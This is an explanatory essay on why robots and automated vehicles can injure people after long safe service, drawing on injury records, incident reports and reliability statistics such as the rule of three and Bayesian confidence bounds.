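# Robots that injure people after long reliable service: how to judge and reduce the risk when sensing degrades or autonomy rises

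## The failure pattern and the terms needed to judge it

Robots weld car bodies, carry goods through warehouses, hold instruments for surgeons and, as automated vehicles, drive on public roads. Many work for months or years without hurting anyone. Then someone proposes to keep the robot running for another year, or to give it more freedom by raising its speed, letting it work in a new area or having fewer people watch it. Often one strong argument for approving the proposal is that nothing bad has happened so far.

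The argument is weaker than it looks, because a robot can be harmless in some circumstances and dangerous in others. A *late failure* is an injury that a robot causes after a long clean record because its sensing degraded, conditions changed or its autonomy increased. A *robot* is any machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or its parts with some independence, so automated vehicles count. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine Tesla crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that the drivers did not know how far poor visibility had impaired the driver-assistance system.

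### An invented warehouse fleet

A hypothetical warehouse, with invented figures throughout, has 50 mobile robots that each work 4,000 hours a year. In its first year, the fleet worked 200,000 robot-hours and injured nobody. The robots drive at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and stop when a laser scanner detects a person. The air is dusty for about 2% of their working hours. The owner now wants to raise their speed to 2.0 metres per second and also send them into a loading bay, where the air is dusty for 30% of hours.

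The 200,000 robot-hours are the fleet's *exposure*, meaning the hours, miles or tasks during which a robot could have injured someone. Exposure is the denominator of any injury rate. It differs from age because a robot switched off in a locked room for a year gets older without adding any exposure.

The *operating conditions* are the places, speeds, weather, tasks and people for which someone has approved the robot. Here they include the existing aisles and a speed of 1.5 metres per second. The owner's proposal would change the place and the speed but not the robots or their software, which is probably why it looks like a small step.

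The record counts only injuries. A *near miss* is an event that could have injured someone but did not, such as a robot stopping a few inches from a worker's ankle. The fleet could have had no near misses in its first year or several hundred, and its injury record would be the same.

### Three questions

An injury is a late failure only if the answer to each of these is yes:

1. Was there a long period without injury?
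2. Did sensing, conditions or autonomy then change?
3. Did the injury come about through that change?

No fixed number of hours makes a robot's service "long", and a high total can make the robot seem more reliable than it is. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of how robots and similar systems fail, warn that strong overall performance may conceal weakness in particular operating conditions. For example, a year of service almost entirely in clear air is little evidence of how a robot performs when the air is not clear.

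Some changes happen on a known date, such as the morning the robots first enter the loading bay, while others are gradual, such as a lens getting dirtier each week. A late failure can also occur when nothing is new. Suppose that in the second year, before the owner has altered anything, one of the robots hits a worker during one of the dusty hours that were always part of the job. The definition counts this as a late failure if the dust made the scanner's data worse than the robot needed and this caused the collision. The warehouse was no more dangerous than on the first day, and the fleet had got through its earlier dusty hours safely, so an investigator who looked only for what was new that year would find nothing.

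Causation takes the most work to establish. The natural test is to ask whether the person would still have been hurt at the same moment with a clean sensor, in the old area, or with the old permissions. An injury can come about through the change even if the underlying defect is old. As Yang and colleagues point out, a wrong assumption can survive development, testing and deployment and have consequences only under particular conditions, and the change may be what brings those conditions about. But a change is not a cause merely because it came before the injury. If the robots move into the loading bay in March, and in April a wheel bearing on one of them seizes for reasons unrelated to the move and tips its load onto someone's foot, the move did not cause the injury, even though the robots had a clean record before it.

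A machine with a small, constant risk of injuring someone will also run for a long time before it does, and in hindsight it will look as though it suddenly went wrong. A long period without injuries therefore doesn't prove that anything changed before the injury that ended it.

All three questions are about an injury that has already happened. Someone reviewing a proposal has to ask instead what is about to change, how that change could hurt someone, and what would interrupt the sequence of events leading to the injury. Answering these questions requires some idea of that sequence.

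### From a sensor reading to a movement

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US workplace-safety agency wrote for its inspectors, describes a robot's parts. Sensors measure the position of the robot's own parts and of the objects around it. A computer called the controller turns those measurements into commands, and actuators, usually electric motors, carry them out. In one of the warehouse robots, the scanner measures distances, software uses them to estimate where the robot is and what is near it, a planner picks a route and a speed, and the wheels turn. The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

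Engineers used to write by hand most of the rules that turn a robot's measurements into commands. In newer robots, a learned model may replace many of these rules. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes current models of this kind as highly sensitive to lighting, to the shape and position of objects and even to the phrasing of the instruction, in ways that designers may be unable to anticipate.

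Each step works on the output of the one before, so an early error carries through to later steps. Yang and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a knock shifts the camera mount on a mobile robot. The software now places an obstacle farther from the planned path than it really is, so the planner chooses a route with too little clearance. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's field of view, and from then on every new plan depends on the old, wrong estimate. If the collision monitor uses the same estimate, it also fails to flag the route and adds little protection. A second camera in another position, or a proximity sensor on a different mount, could break the sequence, but only if it does not share the fault, covers the right spot, reacts soon enough and leaves the robot room to stop.

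People and guards can interrupt the sequence at several points:

- A fence or an interlocked gate keeps people away from the movement altogether, whatever the sensors report.
- *Degradation detection* works at the sensing end. It is the function that notices when sensing has become too poor and warns a person or changes what the robot does.
- A *runtime monitor* is software or hardware that watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, for instance because successive commands contradict each other.
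- A person can refuse to approve an action, or press a stop button. OSHA also describes a hand-held enabling device for people who program a robot from close by: it has three positions, and the robot moves only while they hold it in the middle one.
- Near the end of the chain, a protective device can slow the robot as a person approaches and stop it if the person comes closer. Some robots also limit the force of contact, so that a touch does no injury.

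The *safe state* is the condition that a robot should reach when it cannot continue safely. For a warehouse robot, that usually means standing still with its load secured, but the right state depends on the situation. Yang and colleagues describe how a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the street because its software misclassified the situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible for a faulty car in most other situations.

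### Worse data, unfamiliar conditions, more freedom

*Degraded sensing* means that glare, fog, dust, dirt, wear or lost calibration has made sensor data worse than the robot needs. For example, low winter sun shining into a car's camera can wash out the image of a cyclist.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a robot was trained or tested and those in which it works. For example, the makers of a robot lawnmower might test it with people standing and walking on the grass, and then an owner lies down on the lawn to sunbathe. The camera is clean and the picture is sharp, but the software was never trained or tested on a person in that position.

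A rise in autonomy means the robot has more authority or less supervision. For example, the owner of the same mower used to watch it from the terrace but now lets it run while she is at work. The mower has not changed, but she is no longer there to shout a warning or press the stop button.

A rough way to tell degraded sensing from unfamiliarity is to imagine a perfect sensor in the same place. If the danger would disappear, the problem was degraded sensing; if the robot would still misjudge what is in front of it, the problem was unfamiliarity. A dust cloud can cause both at once, because it blocks part of the scene and produces reflections that may be new to the software. The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and cleaning a lens won't help a robot whose software has never encountered a sunbather.

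For learned models there is a compact way to write down a distribution shift, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses in an analysis of AI failures in general:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the input, such as a scan, and *y* is the correct answer, such as "person" or "pallet". *P* describes how often each combination occurs, in training on the left and in use on the right. The two sides can differ because new kinds of input appear, or because the correct answer for a familiar input has changed. For example, a low, flat shape near the floor might always have been a pallet in the aisles. In the loading bay, a scan that looks just as ordinary might sometimes show a worker kneeling to free a strap.

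According to the same analysis, a difference in conditions does not by itself establish failure, which is in the owner's favour. New paint in the loading bay, for example, may be irrelevant to a laser scanner. It matters which features changed, whether the robot's safety depends on them, and how robust the robot is. So the owner need not discard the first year's evidence when the robots change rooms, but somebody has to decide which parts still apply.

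*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test suite for learned robot models, separates shifts that are in place before a task begins and stay constant from shifts that arise while the robot is working. The loading bay's layout would be a constant shift. If a lorry door opened mid-task and let in a gust of dust, that would be the second kind, and the robot would have to adapt or recover as it worked. Passing a test in a bay that stays the same throughout is weak evidence that it could. Agia notes that even minor shifts can take a learned model beyond the experience it can rely on, and that it may then fail abruptly and without clear warning.

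Autonomy is hard to measure. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study, defines it as the extent to which a robot can carry out its operations without external control, and observes that people can leave a more autonomous robot alone for longer. A single label such as "high autonomy" combines several things that can each change without the others. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in medical care, recommends stating separately what the robot can sense, plan and execute, what its AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without continuous human input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

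*Autonomy creep* is a gradual rise in what a robot may do without a person, through steps that each seem too small to prompt a new safety review. For example, a hospital might let a delivery cart call the lift by itself, let it run at night some months later, and later still stop assigning anyone on the night shift to watch it. OSHA advises keeping the written risk assessment and reviewing it if *any* changes are made to the robot application. If people followed this advice, each of these steps would lead to a review. Yang and colleagues describe how it fails in practice when maintenance or a new configuration changes what the sensors cover, or how well the robot stops, and no review follows.

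The warehouse owner's proposal involves all of these changes at once. Dust could degrade the scanner's data, the loading bay is unfamiliar, and permission to drive faster gives the robot more authority even though nobody changes the software. The changes also make each other worse, because a faster robot needs more distance to stop and dust may make the scanner detect a person later.

### Accidents that do not fit the pattern

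Many robot injuries have a simpler explanation. In one case that OSHA describes, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the maintenance worker's hand. The same accident could happen with a robot that had run for twenty years without injuring anyone. Sensing, conditions and autonomy played no part in the injury, so better sensors are the wrong remedy. The missing safeguard was lockout, the practice of physically locking the power off so that nobody can restore it during the work. The Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites found that many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than in normal operation.

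A second case from the same manual is easier to mistake for a case of sensor degradation. A technician cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was still in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume its program, and the robot struck him. The sensing had improved rather than degraded just before the injury, so this is another accident of servicing a live machine.

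The hardest cases to classify involve people who have grown used to the robot. OSHA names over-familiarity as the most common problem among human errors around robots: workers put themselves in hazardous positions because they know the installation well. The long period without incident then contributes to the injury by changing the worker's habits, while the robot stays the same. How to classify the injury depends on what the worker was there to do, which an accident report that reads only "struck by robot" leaves out. If the worker was just passing by, the injury is an ordinary accident. If the worker's job was to supervise the robot, and months without incident had reduced that supervision to an occasional glance, the robot was in effect running with more autonomy than anyone had approved, and the injury may well be a late failure.

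## What injury records show about robots

Nearly everything known about robot injuries in general comes from short reports written for other purposes, such as registering a death or paying a worker's medical bills. Researchers search these reports for words like "robot", discard the false hits and count the rest. The counts are a good guide to who gets hurt and during what kind of work, but they don't reliably show why the robot moved, which anyone looking for failures after long service needs to know.

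### Deaths in the United States

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal register that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government investigations. The register had no separate code for robots, so he searched the written description of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to check that a robot had played a part.

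Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths (83%) and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases (78%) the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, 12 of them while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

The descriptions mention maintenance in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones. The share that name the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%. Layne suggests that both increases may simply reflect better descriptions, partly because the register allowed more text from 2011, and he treats all such figures as minimums. He also suspects the total is too low, because his search left out terms such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot".

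An older figure of 61 robot-related deaths for 1992–2015 still circulates. It comes from the press release that launched NIOSH's robotics centre (NIOSH, 2017), and it is 20 more than Layne's 41, though it covers two fewer years. *OSHA in the age of robotics* (Paraventi, 2019) traced the 61 to keyword searches of the same register and to unpublished NIOSH analyses. Layne does not discuss the discrepancy, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that the earlier count included more false hits. Layne excluded deaths in which the description mentioned a robot only as part of the person's usual job, and a simple keyword search would keep them. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include, for example, an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023. But the earlier search may also have used more keywords, in which case some of the 20 extra deaths could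 be real robot deaths. The 41 is the better figure to use because Layne explains how he reached it.

### Severe injuries and compensation claims

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examines nonfatal injuries, using the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, mostly about amputations and hospital admissions. It identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. Mobile robots were involved in 30% of these accidents, compared with 17% of the deaths Layne counted. The difference may be partly because mobile robots have become more common in recent years, and partly because a robot that runs over someone's foot seldom kills them.

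The largest collection also includes minor injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's database and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read every description and kept 1,076. About 85% of these claims involved no more than a week off work, and one was for a death.

The "robot-related" claims cover a broader range of injuries than the term suggests. Only 58% were for contact with an object or piece of equipment. Overexertion, which includes straining one's back while lifting a robot part or loading a machine, accounted for 21%, and slips, trips and falls for 11%. The database leaves out the self-employed and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

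The reviewers coded 75.7% of the Ohio claims as collaborative and only 3.2% as autonomous or automatic. "Collaborative" here refers to the kind of work, such as assembly, welding or material handling, and not to cobots, which are robots built to work beside people without a fence. Many of the claims are also too old to involve cobots. The UR5, an early cobot, appeared in 2009, at first only in Denmark and Germany (Hearl, Murashov and colleagues, 2021, *Robotics in the Workplace*). So a large share of the collaborative claims probably involved ordinary industrial arms with people working close by.

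The 3.2% amounts to 34 claims. In one, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. The low share doesn't show that autonomous robots are safe, because nobody knows how many of them Ohio had. The reviewers couldn't tell which category applied to another 21% of the claims.

### Accidents in South Korea

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, collected 369 accidents from South Korean government statistics and investigation reports for 2009–2019. In 52% of them the robot caught or crushed some part of the worker, and 36% were collisions. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and installation or preparation for 11%. The remaining 46% happened during operation, but typically while someone was doing something out of the ordinary, such as removing a foreign object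 without stopping the robot properly. (The study has some loose ends: it names 2007, a year outside its own period, as the one with the fewest accidents.)

Lee and colleagues assign every accident a direct cause, attributing 237 to unsafe behaviour, including 148 cases of "access to dangerous places or parts", and 132 to unsafe conditions, such as malfunctions and breakdowns. The two groups add up to all 369 accidents, so no accident was counted in both. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for late failures. If a worker steps into a robot's path and the robot fails to stop because its scanner is dirty, both causes apply. An investigator who knows where the worker was standing but not that the scanner was dirty will probably record unsafe behaviour.

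### Surgical robots

Unlike the workplace records, records of surgical robots include many events in which nobody was hurt. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013, covering 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Because the researchers could estimate the number of operations, they could calculate a rate of harm, which none of the workplace studies could do. From 2007 onwards, the rate was fairly steady, averaging about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures.

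The most common malfunctions were mechanical or electrical. Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments gave off electrical sparks in 10.5%. Unintended movements made up 8.6%, and problems with the video image 2.6%. The video problems come closest to degraded sensing, but in these systems a surgeon watches the image while moving the instruments with hand controls, and can stop if the image deteriorates. The unintended movements could include failures that appear only after long service, because the category describes what the instrument did but not why. A report to the regulator does not prove that the robot caused the harm, and the study is dated because its data end in 2013.

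### Looking for late failures

Suppose a robot in the invented warehouse hits a worker during a dusty hour because the dust hid her from the scanner. She bruises her shin and sees a doctor. The claim might read, "Employee was walking in aisle and was struck by mobile robot. Contusion to left leg." Reviewers using the Ohio method would code the robot as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered, and the event as struck by an object. Their coding would be correct, but it would not record the dust.

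The Ohio descriptions are one to three sentences long. Reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage in 55% of the claims, or whether it had power in 33%. A description too short to show whether the robot had power will rarely include the state of its sensors, its software version, its hours in service or what someone adjusted the week before. Those facts are needed to answer the three questions that define a late failure.

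The Ohio data still set limits on the share of claims that were late failures. Reviewers coded the robot as unpowered in 202 claims, and a robot without power can't act on a bad sensor reading, so those were almost certainly not late failures. A late failure is conceivable in the other 874 claims, or 81% of the total, but the published figures don't establish that there were any. A range from 0% to 81% is too wide to be a useful estimate, and the other workplace datasets don't narrow it.

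There are two ways to read this. Either late failures are rare, or they happen and the records can't pick them up.

The better evidence that injuries from bad sensors are rare comes from the few accidents investigated in detail, because an investigator at the scene might notice a bad sensor. Layne describes four such accidents, all fatal. In each, the robot had power when it should have been shut down or locked out. The first, in 1984, killed a die-cast operator who had 15 years of experience, according to Hearl and colleagues.

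Another of the four involved a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in 2015. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* that the vehicle navigated by laser, and that when something blocked its path, it sounded an alarm and stopped until the obstruction was gone. Investigators believe that a worker heard the alarm and bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area the sensor covered, to pull away a piece of plastic. He had not pressed the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed work and the forks came down on him.

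NIOSH's *Center for Occupational Robotics Research* (2019) notes that he died despite engineering controls. As far as the account shows, those controls worked as designed. The sensor detected the plastic and the vehicle stopped, so there is no sign of degraded sensing. The danger came from the automatic restart combined with a blind spot under the forks, both present from the start.

Hearl and colleagues also summarise a 1987 report on 32 robot incidents, which attributed most of the injuries to poor workplace design and human error rather than to sensor or engineering failures. The report included sensors as a possible cause, but a typical robot of the 1980s repeated a fixed program and sensed very little, so there were few ways bad sensor data could make it fail.

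The newer figures have much the same limitation. Layne thought that most of the 41 deaths he studied involved traditional industrial robots, and 87% of the Ohio claims involved fixed-base robots. For arms behind fences, the first reading seems broadly right to me, because people mostly get hurt when they enter the fenced area while the power is on. For mobile robots that share a floor with people and rely on sensors to avoid them, the records contain too few cases, with too little detail, to support either reading.

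Better records would help more than better analysis of the existing ones. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed descriptions in OSHA's reports, and Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number. The model number would let an investigator find out what sensors the robot had, though it wouldn't be enough on its own to identify a failure after long service.

### Falling claims and missing exposure

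Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and claims with eight or more days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues think that better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. But they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the employers, and injuries per robot-hour would have been a better measure than injuries per employee.

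Without a count of robot-hours, the number of claims doesn't show how much the injury rate changed. If robot-hours in the insured workplaces doubled over those two decades, claims per robot-hour fell by about three quarters. If robot-hours halved, for instance because big manufacturers closed or began to insure themselves, the rate hardly changed. The first case is surely nearer the truth, given that worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. But that is a guess about Ohio based on global figures.

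The trend by industry is less certain. Claims in manufacturing dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but part of that drop could come from factories replacing their own staff with agency workers, whose injuries are counted under services. Over the period, 98 of the claims filed under services came from agency workers in manufacturing settings. Some injured workers also never file a claim, because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

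Even a real improvement in overall safety could hide a rise in late failures. In an invented example, yearly claims fall from 70 to 35 because employers put up fences and enforce lockout, while the claims caused by late failures rise from two to four.

Deaths raise the same difficulty. *Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) presents the 41 US deaths under the heading that traditional robots have a good safety record. Fewer than two deaths a year is a small number, but the register can't be used to tell whether it is small for the amount of work people did near robots. Each five- or six-year period had between seven and nine deaths. That steady count would be encouraging if the number of people working near robots grew quickly over the same time, and less so if most of the new robots stood behind fences where nobody went.

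Lee and colleagues state that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. They do not adjust for the number of robots, although Hearl and colleagues say South Korea is the leading user of robots for production. Robotaxis are an exception because their operators count miles, so crash rates can be calculated.

### The death at the packing plant

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man in his forties and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. The news agency Yonhap (2023) reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box of peppers, and media around the world repeated this description. According to Yonhap, he worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run that had already been delayed two days by a sensor problem.

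If this version is right, the case looks like a failure of perception. But police gave the Associated Press (2023) a different account. The head of investigations at the local police station described the robot as a simple machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, with no advanced AI. Another officer, who asked not to be named, said security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, and that this had probably triggered the robot. He firmly denied that the robot had confused a person with a box.

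According to the police account, the sensor correctly detected a box, so even a perfect box sensor would have triggered the same movement. Nothing kept the arm from moving while a person stood within reach, and in that respect the death resembles the maintenance deaths in Layne's count.

Some doubt remains because the officer was anonymous, the police were still investigating both technical defects and human error, and the earlier sensor problem could have contributed in a way the footage doesn't show. Still, the claim that the robot mistook a man for a box is the weakest part of the story. The evidence for a failure after long reliable service is also weak, because the man was testing a robot already known to have a fault and neither account describes such a period of service.

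News stories also described a 2021 injury at Tesla's factory in Texas as a robot attacking someone. The Information (2023) reported that an engineer was working on software for robots that handle aluminium car parts. He and his colleagues had switched off two of the robots, but a third was still on, and it pinned him against a surface and cut his back and arm. If that account is correct, the robot was making its normal movements in a place where nobody should have been standing, and the remedy is again lockout.

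### Humanoid robots at shows and in tests

Humanoids hardly appear in the workplace datasets, all of which end by 2022. The public learns about their accidents mainly from videos and from the robots' owners, and a video is poor evidence of cause. In February 2025, a humanoid at a festival in China lurched towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. The organisers called it a robot failure, but a stumble would have looked much the same, and the cause remains unknown without the robot's logs.

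In another case that year, a humanoid belonging to REK, a company that stages robot fights, thrashed while hanging from a stand. The company's head blamed his team for running a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a program constantly corrects the robot's balance. With no floor to push against, its corrections would have no effect, and it might make larger and larger ones. If he is right, this was a near miss caused by distribution shift. It hardly counts as a late failure, though, because nobody has described a long record of safe operation before it.

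In 2026, one humanoid robot kicked a child at a show and another kicked away an engineer's controller. How to classify these incidents depends on whether the kicks were scripted. A robot performing a fixed dance or martial-arts routine will kick at the same point in the music even if a child has come close, so the organisers needed a barrier and someone to watch it. Better perception would help only if the robot could interrupt the routine. If the robot was choosing its movements as it went along, an investigator would need to know what it sensed and which commands it issued. The loss of the controller is worrying in either case, because the person holding it may have had no other way to stop the robot.

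## How much a long record without injury proves

The warehouse fleet worked 200,000 robot-hours in its first year and injured nobody. That record puts an upper limit on the robots' plausible injury rate, but the limit is higher than most people would guess. It is much higher for the hours worked in dust, which the owner's proposal would multiply.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every robot-hour carries the same small chance of an injury, λ, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on any other. The probability of working *n* hours without an injury is then

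$$P(\text{no injury in } n \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The higher λ is, the luckier a clean record would be. By convention, statisticians find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance and treat anything higher as ruled out. Setting the expression above to 0.05 gives λ*n* = 2.996, so the highest rate that the record leaves open is

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

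Statisticians call this limit the 95% upper bound, and the shortcut for calculating it the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. A surgeon who has operated 300 times without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

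For the warehouse fleet, 3/200,000 comes to 1.5 injuries per 100,000 robot-hours, or three a year. The owner can't rule out that rate, because a fleet that averaged three injuries a year would still have a year without injury about one time in twenty. He can rule out an average of ten a year, because the chance of a year without injury would then be about 1 in 22,000.

Both assumptions are doubtful for late failures. The rule assumes a constant rate, but late failures often happen because a worn part or a new task has raised it. The robots may also not fail independently, because all 50 have the same software and the same model of scanner. If a cloud of dust blinds one, it will probably blind the others in that aisle, so the owner learns little more from ten robot-hours in the cloud than from one. The true bound is therefore probably higher than 3/*n*.

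### Splitting the hours by condition

The air was dusty for 2% of the first year, or 4,000 robot-hours. The robots injured nobody in those hours either, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3/4,000, or 7.5 injuries per 10,000 dusty hours. That is 50 times the bound for the whole year. The higher bound makes little difference in the aisles, because 4,000 dusty hours a year at that rate would again produce three injuries.

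In the loading bay the air is dusty for 30% of hours. If the whole fleet worked there all year, it would have 60,000 dusty hours, and

$$60{,}000 \times \frac{7.5}{10{,}000} = 45$$

So the same clean record does not rule out 45 injuries a year. If the robots spent only a tenth of their time in the bay, that number would be 4.5.

The 45 is an upper bound, not a forecast. The robots might injure nobody in the bay, and the record gives no reason to expect dozens of injuries. The bound depends heavily on the convention of using the injury rate that would have given the fleet a 5% chance of a clean record in dust. At the rate that would have given it a 50% chance, the bay would produce about ten injuries a year. The 45 does show how little the first year tested the robots in dust.

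The true figure for the proposal could also be higher than 45, because the calculation assumes that an hour of dust in the bay is no more dangerous than an hour in the aisles, and that the robots still drive at 1.5 metres per second. The robots have no operating hours at 2.0 metres per second, with or without dust, so *n* = 0 and the rule of three gives no bound for that speed.

Adding bounds together also exaggerates the risk. The clear hours and the dusty hours each have a bound of three injuries a year, which adds up to six, although the bound for the undivided year was three. Splitting the year into ten kinds of weather would give 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such figures compounds their pessimism and makes comparisons between options incoherent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly criticizes using a 95%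 bound in a later prediction or decision, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Being candid here means using whatever else the owner knows about the robots, such as how the scanner performed in the maker's tests.

### Driving to prove safety

The same calculation applies to automated vehicles, on a larger scale. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

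That is the best case, because real fleets will sooner or later have a fatal crash. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. If the fleet's rate is only 5% lower, it takes 215 billion miles.

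As the vehicles get safer, they crash less often, so it takes longer to measure their crash rate precisely. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

They calculated shorter distances for injuries. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate, and 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement. Both were still long distances in 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

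Derek Jones, a software engineer, called the 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list for safety specialists. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that this answers a different question. Kalra and Paddock asked what would justify putting a vehicle on the roads in large numbers, whereas Jones assumes a large fleet is already there, with the public taking part in the test. Regulators face the same problem with airliners. Most types turn out to be safe, but a regulator has to decide about a new type before it has flown passengers for years.

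### Evidence from before the first hour

More than twenty years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini had worked out how little a test without failures shows about very reliable software, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Their standard example was the requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

Their method is Bayesian. It starts from the evidence that someone has before the test and calculates how far the test should change that person's mind. If a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is

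$$P = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}$$

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the earlier evidence. When *a* is 1, *b* works roughly like extra hours of clean experience. Someone who starts with no evidence can set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, and the formula becomes $t_0/(t_0 + t)$. After any clean period, the chance that the next period of the same length will also be clean is then one half. Someone would have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before the formula gave an even chance of another billion.

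On this reasoning, the warehouse fleet has a 50% chance of a second year without injury if the first year is the owner's only evidence. That figure depends on how ignorance is represented. Another common choice, with *a* set to one half, gives 71%.

Now suppose that the owner has good evidence from elsewhere, such as independent tests of the braking system and the maker's records from near-identical warehouses, and that it is equivalent to 1.8 million hours without injury. The chance of a clean year was then already 90% before the fleet's first day. After one clean year, the chance of a second is 91%, only one percentage point higher, so nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier evidence. Without that evidence, the fleet would have needed ten clean years to reach 91%, instead of one.

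The result then depends on whether the earlier evidence should count for 1.8 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini doubted most of the usual sources of such evidence. A good development process has rarely produced enough comparable systems to measure how often it succeeds, and a mathematical proof covers a description of the software rather than the machine in its surroundings. In their example, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. The observer must already believe it has that chance before the test begins. Strigini still holds that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

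According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

One option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better than that needs a separate safety mechanism. In a warehouse, this could be a fence around the loading bay, so that the owner would no longer need to show that the robots detect people in dust almost every time. But the fence must stay shut while the robots are moving, which could make it harder to load the lorries.

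### Updates and new sites

All these calculations assume that the robot and its work stay the same. A software update breaks that assumption, because the robot built up its record running the old version.

The update may be an improvement, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse than the old one it could be. The only way they saw to become confident that a repair hadn't done this was to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The reliability of some large programs levels off after many repairs, and the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

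They also give a formula that is useful to anyone relying on a maker's good reputation. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed the next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. They applied it to software development methods, but it also works for updates. If a maker's first eight updates were harmless, the ninth has a 90% chance of being harmless too. That is high enough to justify installing it on two robots first, but not on all 50 overnight.

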